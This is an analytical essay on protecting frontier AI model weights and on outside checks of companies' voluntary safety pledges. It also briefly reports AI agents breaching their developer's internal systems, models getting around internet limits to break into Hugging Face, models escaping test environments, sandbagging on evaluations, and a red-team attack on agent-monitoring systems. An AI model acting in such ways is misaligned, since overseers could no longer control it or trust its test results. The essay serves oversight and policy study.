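Many of a model's safeguards, such as the classifiers that block dangerous exchanges and the systems that watch for misuse, run separately from its weights, on computers the developer controls. In a May 2025 report on ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, Anthropic explained that a thief could run stolen weights elsewhere without these protections and question the model indefinitely. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an online commentary on the company's report of that name, the public Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos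 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has classifiers that block more. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

Stealing a model is far cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

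The developer also can't undo a theft. A stolen copy, like published weights, is beyond its control.

### Four duties without a standard

Pledge 3 sets no numerical standard or compliance test for any of its four duties. Two duties, treating unreleased weights as core intellectual property and running an insider-threat programme, require no more care than the company already takes with its most valuable secrets. A third limits access to people whose jobs require it, but the company decides what each job involves, so if 2,000 engineers use the weights in their work, all of them can have access.

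The fourth duty, to store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", has a more basic problem because the White House text doesn't specify which attackers the environment should keep out. A system that stops a criminal gang may not stop an intelligence service.

The pledge requires a company to protect a model's weights until it publishes them, even after it starts selling online access to the model. This makes sense as a rule about storage because, as RAND pointed out, there is no value in protecting particular copies of something anyone can download. But publication also makes the weights available to people who would otherwise have had to steal them, and the pledge lets the company decide whether to publish. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the resulting risks.

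### RAND's attack routes and security levels

The pledge lacks a scale of security, but RAND's study provides one based on who is attacking. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts, including senior security staff at leading AI companies and national security officials, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine categories. Some are ordinary, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated, tricking an employee out of a password or finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Others include bribery, tampering with equipment before delivery and armed break-ins. The study found that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 methods. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

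Strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. For example, a bribed employee can still steal the weights of a company with excellent network security.

RAND then defined five security levels by the attacker that each should withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | A second proof of identity at login |
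| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

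A company can reach SL1 mostly by using modern commercial products with sensible settings. SL2 requires good security practice throughout the company and monitoring of every copy of the weights. It doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

At SL3, the company has to assume that an attacker, perhaps an employee, may already have some access. At SL4, it builds its most critical protections into hardware rather than relying on software alone, which makes work somewhat less convenient and productive. At SL5, it keeps the weights off any outside network, except for the copies that serve customers. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that developing the necessary measures might take about five years.

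The study also calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a one-in-four chance of getting through any single layer, two layers reduce the chance of success to 1 in 16, four to 1 in 256 and eight to about 1 in 65,000. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's password opens all eight, an attacker who steals it can get through them all.

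The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. Pledge 3 fits both views because it limits access by job and sets no maximum number of people.

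### What developers disclose about their level

In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker noted that this wasn't publicly stated anywhere.

Anthropic describes its level by naming the attackers it does and doesn't defend against. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its ASL-3 protections cover most attackers outside governments, including cybercriminals and corporate spies. They do not cover:

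- state programmes that target the company specifically
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources
- "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights

The company wrote that defending against states and sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Its aim therefore matches RAND's SL3 for outside criminals but falls short for insiders.

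The report names ten controls. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights, staff devices run only pre-approved software, and people with privileged access must log in again every hour. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, a low limit makes them slow to copy. A thief copying a two-terabyte model would need less than six hours at 100 megabytes a second but 23 days at one megabyte a second, which would give the company much longer to notice. Anthropic's description of the control doesn't include the limit.

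Until May 2025, the ASL-3 standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. That same month, Anthropic announced that its ASL-3 protections were in place.

The company argued that this kind of model could cause a catastrophe only if many people had unguarded access to it, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them that access. It added that few employees could steal the weights. But a single employee who put the weights online would give everyone unguarded access. The change also excluded people with access to the weights, whom an insider-threat programme most needs to watch. The change did not break pledge 3, which requires a company to have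 a programme but doesn't specify whom the programme must be able to stop.

Anthropic also offers its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Its February 2026 definition of a sophisticated insider doesn't make clear whether staff at those companies count.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, changing what would trigger stronger security. Williams and Freund gave RAND-level security as an example of the measures affected. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" when a model could replace a world-leading weapons specialist, and also when models could automate AI research. At the first threshold, Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. At the second, it promises ambitious research projects on defending against the best-resourced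 attackers. Apart from its two conditional promises about competitors, no test result would oblige Anthropic to reach SL4.

The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap gives more specific plans, as public goals rather than firm commitments. As of October, Anthropic (2026) aimed to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It also thought its models could plausibly automate research as soon as early 2027, months before that deadline, though it expected to have met most of its goals by then.

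The roadmap also shows how a company can make its progress easier to check. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and it postponed a study of them from mid-May to the end of September to let staff work on more immediate improvements. By October it had built a prototype and judged the goal broadly achieved. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the old wording, shows that the goal had included "commensurate physical security controls". The company acknowledged in its October update that it had not focused on those. Readers can compare the two texts and judge the company's verdict for themselves.

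### Thefts, leaks and copies

By 2024, RAND knew that at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had leaked irretrievably. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Neither leak broke pledge 3, because Meta's came four months before the pledges and Mistral never signed them.

In other intrusions at AI companies, the attackers were not reported to have taken weights. In early 2023, someone got into an internal forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public, who found out from the New York Times more than a year later.

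In 2026 a group used Claude Mythos without authorisation. techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, describes how they guessed the model's online location. They used information exposed in a breach at Mercor, a company that makes training data, and access that one member had through contract work. They did not have a copy of the weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off, which it could not have done if they had stolen the weights.

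An attacker may also go through another company. Fireworks AI, which helps businesses run AI models, suffered two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that in the second, criminals attacked a cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines. They gained access to billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data", which is too vague to show whether any customer's model was included. Pledge 3 doesn't mention suppliers, whereas RAND's SL3 requires their security to be in line with the developer's.

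A developer's own models can now break into its systems. OpenAI's agents breached the company's internal systems in 2026 and were able to read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A model can also be imitated without stealing its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six Chinese companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The original weights never leave the developer's servers, so a company could fully keep pledge 3 and still lose much of a model's value this way. The imitation may lack abilities that the original's safeguards kept out of its answers.

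RAND included distillation among its 38 attack routes because it gives a rival a model with similar abilities. Anthropic's early policy also promised to protect even its less capable models against distillation. The company dropped that promise for those models in October 2024, saying they had not reached a dangerous level of ability.

None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights, but this is only weak evidence that no one has stolen any. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, so a company could sincerely deny a theft that had already happened. The public broadcaster KQED gave a similar warning about AI models that had escaped their test environments, saying that other developers' silence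 doesn't necessarily mean they have had no such incidents.

### Proving security without helping thieves

A company that describes its defences in full shows attackers where the gaps are, but if it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is being careful or has no defences to report. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, gave companies an average score of 17% on the weight-security pledge, but acknowledged that security concerns might explain some of their silence.

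Public reporting conflicts with security, but less than it first appears. A thief would benefit from knowing the exact data limit or which alarms don't work, but would gain little from learning that staff use hardware keys, as they do at many companies. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic named its ten controls, removed some details about two-person approval for public safety reasons, and marked where it had removed them. It also disclosed which attackers it could not stop, which is probably more useful to a thief than anything else in the list. There is no obvious reason other companies couldn't publish as much.

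An outside auditor could inspect a developer's defences under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a conclusion. Anthropic has done part of this. Outside auditors reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and, according to the company, made important suggestions. However, its May 2025 report does not attach their findings, and its account of the audits does not name the auditors.

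Anthropic has also tested a way for an outside reviewer to check what it withholds. For a pilot report on sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the text it had removed from the public version and asked whether the removals were appropriate. METR (2026) again received non-public evidence for a review the following February. Both reviews dealt mainly with the risk of sabotage by a model, not the risk of weight theft.

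The current policy requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a model able to automate research and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report. Even when a review takes place, reading a report about security reveals less than trying to breach it. The auditors that six companies agreed to hire under the September 2026 accord could do more, if the control standards due in January cover weights.

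Anthropic's staff can also check its security claims, since at least 200 employees must receive the complete risk report and could object if it misdescribed the company's security. Until July 2026, the policy required the company to give the complete version to all regular-clearance staff. The company reduced the number because some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely. The change lowers the risk of a leak, but it also means fewer people can spot a false statement.

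**Certification.** Companies already use this method. Anthropic's certifications and attestations include ISO 27001, an international standard for information security management, and SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor checks whether controls have worked over a period of time. These are outside checks, and customers can ask which standards a company meets without learning details that would help someone break in. But both apply to companies of all kinds, and neither was designed to determine whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model.

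RAND's levels would fit the question better, but RAND did not design them as a compliance regime, so there is no official certificate for SL3. The levels do include existing standards, such as the US government's FedRAMP High requirements for cloud services, which are part of SL4. A FedRAMP certificate could therefore confirm only part of a level. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a group called the SL5 Task Force is working to turn the top level into a standard that AI companies could adopt.

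Government specialists could run penetration tests in which they try to steal the weights with the company's permission. RAND recommends realistic attacks by expert outside teams from security level 3 (SL3) upwards, and adds repeated attempts to extract the weights at SL4. A state agency would know more than most private firms about how other states attack, and RAND expected that reaching SL5 would require help from the national security community.

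The public accounts of the American and British testing agreements describe tests of models but do not describe attempts to break into the developers' own systems. A company might also hesitate to show a government exactly how to steal its model weights, which are its most valuable property. If the agency needed its own copy of the model, that copy would also have to be secure, because RAND lists less protected copies as a possible route of attack.

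A company could publish its security level and its auditor's name in one sentence: "On 1 October, [auditor] found that we met SL3, except for insiders with direct access to the weights." Thieves would learn little from this, but the public would have a claim specific enough to be proved wrong and a named firm whose reputation would suffer if it were. The statement needs a date because a new data centre or a hundred new staff can change the result.

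Anthropic has come closest to this by publishing which attackers its security does and doesn't cover, but that is its own assessment, not a named auditor's. The method would also need an agreed way to measure the levels, because RAND's own experts disagreed about what SL3 should include, and a company could choose a lenient auditor. A company at SL2 would have good reason not to disclose its level, since doing so might attract attackers. But if several companies with better security published their levels, outsiders could reasonably start to treat silence from the others as a warning.

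## Scoring the pledges from public documents

The 17% average for weight security comes from the most detailed attempt so far to check the White House pledges from outside. Wang and colleagues, who had no special access to any company, split each pledge into yes-or-no questions and searched the companies' own publications for answers. The method is cheap and anyone can repeat it, but it measures what companies publish about themselves, which may differ from what they do.

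The only earlier check on this scale was by a journalist, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review. In July 2024 she asked the seven original signatories what they had done in the first year, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information and public reporting.

### From a promise to a yes-or-no question

The study has 30 of these questions, called indicators, with two to seven for each pledge. Each takes its wording directly from the White House text. Pledge 3, for example, becomes three indicators: whether the company keeps its weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to people whose jobs require it. Scoring 16 signatories on 30 indicators required 480 decisions.

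The researchers collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, system cards and policies. They then ran a standard query through Perplexity, an AI search tool, for every combination of company and indicator, and read the pages it found. They counted only information that the company itself published by 31 December 2024, which ruled out news reports, leaks and outside analysis. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship model on that date.

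Two authors independently scored all 480 combinations, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The paper calls 75.6% substantial agreement, but the figure isn't corrected for chance. Two people who each answered "yes" at random 53% of the time, the rate in the final scores, would agree on about half of the decisions, so the scorers' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the pledges. Since two careful readers differed on a quarter of the decisions, a company could dispute some of its zeros in good faith.

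### The results

OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with four (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

The mean was about 53%. The published paper gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its text, while the journal's web page gives 52%. These differences are too small to affect the conclusions.

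The table shows the scores for testing, information sharing, weight security and public reporting.

| Pledge | Indicators | Average | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Anthropic and OpenAI, 100% | Six companies, 0% |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 53% | Anthropic and OpenAI, 100% | Several companies, 25% |
| 3. Weight security | 3 | 17% | Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, 67% | Eleven companies, 0% |
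| 6. Public reporting | 7 | 64% | Anthropic, 100% | Apple, 14% |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for testing all the risk areas named in pledge 1. They were also the only two credited with sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements with the American testing centre in 2024. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum, since they all belonged to a consortium that the centre had set up.

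The overall score counts every indicator equally, so a company could score zero on weight security and still reach 90%. Thirteen of the indicators concern rewards for finding flaws, labels for AI-generated media, societal research and work on social problems. On the other 17, which cover the four pledges in the table, Anthropic satisfied 16 and OpenAI 14, although OpenAI scored higher overall.

### Checking the weight-security average

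The 16 signatories could score at most 48 points in total on weight security, one each for three indicators. According to the paper, eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, so the other five could have had at most two points each, or 10 of 48 (20.8%) in total. The average of 17% in the abstract is consistent with this, but the 22.9% given in the text is impossible because it exceeds that maximum. The final version, published in October 2025, still contains both figures.

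The difference comes from Palantir's score in the appendix to the longer version. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have two points each, and Amazon and Google have one each, which makes 8 of 48 (16.7%). The appendix also gives Palantir all three points by default because, to the authors' knowledge, it doesn't develop frontier models, and this raises the total to 11 of 48 (22.9%). Elsewhere, the paper lists Palantir as one of the eleven companies with zero.

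Neither a zero nor full marks suits Palantir, which may have no frontier weights to protect, because a zero makes it look careless and full marks make it look secure. Leaving Palantir out would give a total of 8 out of 45, or 17.8%.

Default points make a bigger difference to the pledge on labelling AI-generated images and sound, which has the highest average score, at 92%. Fourteen companies have full marks, many because they don't make models that produce images or sound. The eight that do average about 84%.

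Meta's zero on weight security is also hard to interpret, since pledge 3 doesn't apply to the weights that Meta had published.

### No evidence and non-compliance

A zero means that the scorers didn't find enough evidence in a company's publications, not that the company broke its promise. Apart from pledge 6 and a line in pledge 1 about disclosing procedures, the White House text does not require companies to publish evidence that they are keeping the pledges.

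Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, yet it scored zero on all three red-teaming indicators. It hadn't published enough detail to show that the internal exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security, or that the external ones were part of an organised programme. Adobe had also tested its systems but lost its point for internal red-teaming for a similar reason. Readers couldn't tell whether either company had carried out the tests it promised.

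A zero is stronger evidence of a breach for some pledges than for others. For public reporting, missing evidence comes close to non-compliance, because a report that nobody can find does not inform the public. However, the pledge applies only to models within its scope, and the study treated each company's flagship model as covered. For weight security, a zero is much weaker evidence, since a company may have good reasons to keep its defences private. Some companies may also lack permission to publish what they have shared with governments.

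A point can also be misleading, because companies earned credit for steps that met a minimum standard even when their other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child exploitation. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research by developing its Preparedness Framework, which is a company policy.

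Anthropic was the only company credited with an insider-threat programme, because its security standard mentioned one. It would presumably have kept the point after May 2025, when it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that standard covered.

A company can therefore raise its score by writing down what it already does, or by writing a policy that it follows poorly. This favours large companies with staff to write such documents. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. Some of that gap may reflect better safety work, but the scores can't show how much.

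Eight companies had published their own accounts of how they were meeting the pledges, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of these accounts. Meta, for instance, counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing information that wasn't already public. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken, but they did not treat the page as proof of compliance.

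### What the authors recommend

The study ends with three recommendations for future commitments. Governments should word them precisely, stating a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They should also fit each commitment to the company's role, so that a firm that mostly uses other developers' models doesn't have to promise to protect weights. The White House had already tailored commitments this way in September 2024, when it obtained pledges on sexual images made without consent. Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different kinds of platforms.

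The third recommendation is to make public verification possible. Each company could, for example, publish a report six months after signing, listing what it did under each pledge and whether it would have done so anyway. This would make many of the study's zero scores easier to interpret, because a blank answer would show that the company had declined to respond, though the reports would still be the companies' own accounts.

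### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to score, because it had a product and a deadline. METR's list from soon after that deadline, in February 2025, sorts the 20 signatories as follows:

- **Published a framework (12):** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was still a draft
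- **Published none (6):** 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu
- **Published something else (2):** IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices

In December 2025 METR still counted twelve. The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers only nine companies, seven of them Seoul signatories. By 3 June 2026, nearly sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not published a framework.

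On 19 February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which covered the original sixteen signatories. Its verdict was harsher than METR's: most signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. METR lists Meta and xAI among the companies that published frameworks, but the two results are compatible because METR records whether a framework exists, while The Midas Project also judged whether it did what the company had promised. Meta's framework, for example, offered protection against theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", which leaves Meta to decide how much security is worth paying for.

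METR warns that listing a framework does not mean endorsing it. Its December comparison found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, but not in those from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. The Seoul text requires thresholds for severe risk, which need not be capability thresholds, so those three companies have not necessarily broken their commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines the content much more closely, judging each of twelve developers against 65 criteria.

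A simple count also misses later changes. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4. Anthropic counts as having published a framework throughout, even though version 3.0 removed its promise to pause training. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from the time of the summit, complained that people noticed which companies had safety plans but paid almost no attention to what the plans said or whether the companies followed them.

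### Two broader indices

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, used much the same method as the White House study to score 13 companies on 100 indicators. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both, so the studies are not fully independent. The index measures how much a company discloses about building a model, the model itself and its use after release, on topics ranging from training data and energy use to risk evaluations and economic effects.

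The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in December 2025. IBM scored 95 in the latest edition, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year.

Part of the general fall comes from changes to the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team updated the indicators and made several stricter. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

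A company's rank depends heavily on what the ranking measures. IBM leads the transparency index but scored 53% on the White House pledges, and it is one of the two companies that METR could not count as having published a Seoul framework. OpenAI came first on the White House pledges but is in the transparency index's middle group, which averages 36. A company can describe its training data in detail and publish very little about catastrophic risks, or the reverse.

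The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, relies on expert judgement instead of adding up points. For its July 2026 edition, seven reviewers read evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table compares the results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December.

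| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Small changes in these scores mean little. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03 points, which was enough to lower its grade, and one passage of the July report still gives it a C+. Between the editions, the institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. The scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell by about half a point, which is harder to explain by these changes.

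The Future of Life Institute's index covers much that companies never promised, so a low grade is not evidence of a broken promise. One indicator is whether they endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The index also doesn't resolve the questions that the White House study left unanswered. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and that they disclose too little for it to assess how well they protect model weights.

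Its advantage is that it sends companies a survey, which can produce a clear "no" where a document search finds nothing. OpenAI replied that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents. Yet Wang and colleagues had given OpenAI full marks for information sharing, partly because of its agreement with the American testing centre. Both findings can be correct, since a company can let officials test a model without being required to tell them about a danger it discovers itself.

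Sharing between companies is just as hard to confirm. The index records that members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had exchanged such information, but it did not name the firms involved or describe what they shared, so one company might have supplied nearly all of it.

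The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. METR's list would not show these changes, because all four companies still have a published framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

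### Whether the scores or the pledges changed anything

None of these trackers has shown that a score led a company to test a model more carefully or protect its weights better. There is better evidence that scoring leads companies to publish more, at least for a while.

For the 2024 transparency index, the researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and fourteen did. According to Wan and colleagues, these companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The index very probably caused these disclosures, because the companies prepared the reports for it. Some of the disclosures were modest, such as confirmation that a company had not used human labour to create its training data.

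The effect did not last at every company. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and xAI. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all scored in the middle, and the researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The Future of Life Institute's survey has a similar record. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called the participation of five leading companies a first and a win for transparency. Five companies answered again in 2026, but xAI failed to respond for the first time since the index's first edition.

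Scores may also work indirectly, by giving campaigners information they can use. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an older index that rates technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Kogen interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups and found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. Nobody has done a comparable study of the AI indices.

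It is even harder to establish whether the White House pledges themselves changed anything. Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, after they had signed, and did not score any company that had refused to sign. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the pledges. Some points would have been easy to earn without any pledge. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models can do, information they also use to sell the models.

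The Seoul commitments offer the best evidence of an effect. When companies signed them in May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks or similar documents. Soon after the February 2025 deadline, twelve companies had one, and the number was the same at the end of 2025. The number rose before the deadline and not after it, as one would expect if the commitments had prompted companies to publish.

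Some companies may have published frameworks in anticipation of laws or to satisfy customers, so this isn't proof that the pledges led them to publish. In the Future of Life Institute's sample, five of the seven Seoul signatories have a framework, while the two companies that didn't sign, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, have none. That isn't conclusive either, because all five are American or American-owned and the two non-signatories are Chinese. The difference may have more to do with where the companies operate than with what they signed.

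Publishing a framework also doesn't show that a company follows it. The 2026 index lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's as still in progress two years after Seoul. For such details, the index relies on the companies' own survey answers, which readers can't check using public documents alone.

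## Outside evaluators and auditors

Someone who works inside a company for a few weeks can check things that a reader of its publications can't, such as when a test took place and which results the company left out. Developers have let outsiders test their models since at least 2023. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let outside researchers work on site with internal records. But the companies still choose the evaluators, and they can remove material from the published reports.

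### Testing, reviewing and auditing

Outside evaluators, reviewers and auditors do different jobs, which press reports often conflate. If a company reports that it tested a new model's cyber ability before release and found it below the danger threshold, an evaluator can run a separate cyber test and see whether the result is similar. A reviewer can read the company's full report, including unpublished evidence, and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An auditor can use dated records to check whether the test finished before the release decision and whether the people named in the company's safety framework saw the results. A company could do well on any one of these checks and badly on the other two.

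Evaluation is the most common form of outside scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for stricter outside checks, says existing assessments focus on what models can do and how they tend to behave, and cover comparatively little of how companies manage risk. By the paper's strict definition, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three ways the company used outsiders: independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which specialists tried realistic tasks on a model. None of these was a check on whether OpenAI followed its framework.

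Reviewing a developer's risk report can reveal weaknesses that more tests of the model would not. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and broad questions, and thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

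### What each level of access can show

The table goes from the least access to the most. Each level adds to the one above it.

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | Pledge it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product behaves | Whether a system card describes the product accurately (pledge 6) |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past them | The company's results on dangerous abilities (pledges 1 and 6) |
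| Written reasoning, training versions and weights | Whether the model recognises tests or hides what it can do | Whether the company's tests were any good (pledge 1) |
| Staff and internal documents | What the company tested, when, and who saw the results | Timing of tests, omitted results, information sharing and the Seoul frameworks |

OpenAI gave outside groups early versions of GPT-5, and those testing biology and cyber abilities got versions both with and without safeguards. Several other groups could read the model's raw reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. That text can reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

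Even this much access misses a lot if it comes only at the end of development. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo's main example is a 2026 incident that a test of the finished model could not have caught, in which OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

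METR tried a way around this problem early in 2026. Four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved what non-public information could appear in the public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The exercise covers a company as a whole and isn't tied to a product launch, so it can cover internal models that pledge 6 leaves out.

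Weight security remains hard to check, even for evaluators with inside access. An evaluator with a staff laptop might notice that too many people can reach the weights, but this does not replace the penetration tests that RAND recommends. OpenAI's 2026 assessors are studying models' behaviour, their internal workings and the systems that monitor them, rather than weight security.

Giving outside evaluators more access also gives attackers more targets. METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

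### METR at Anthropic

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. It dates the first such assessment to March 2026. That month METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

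On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them.

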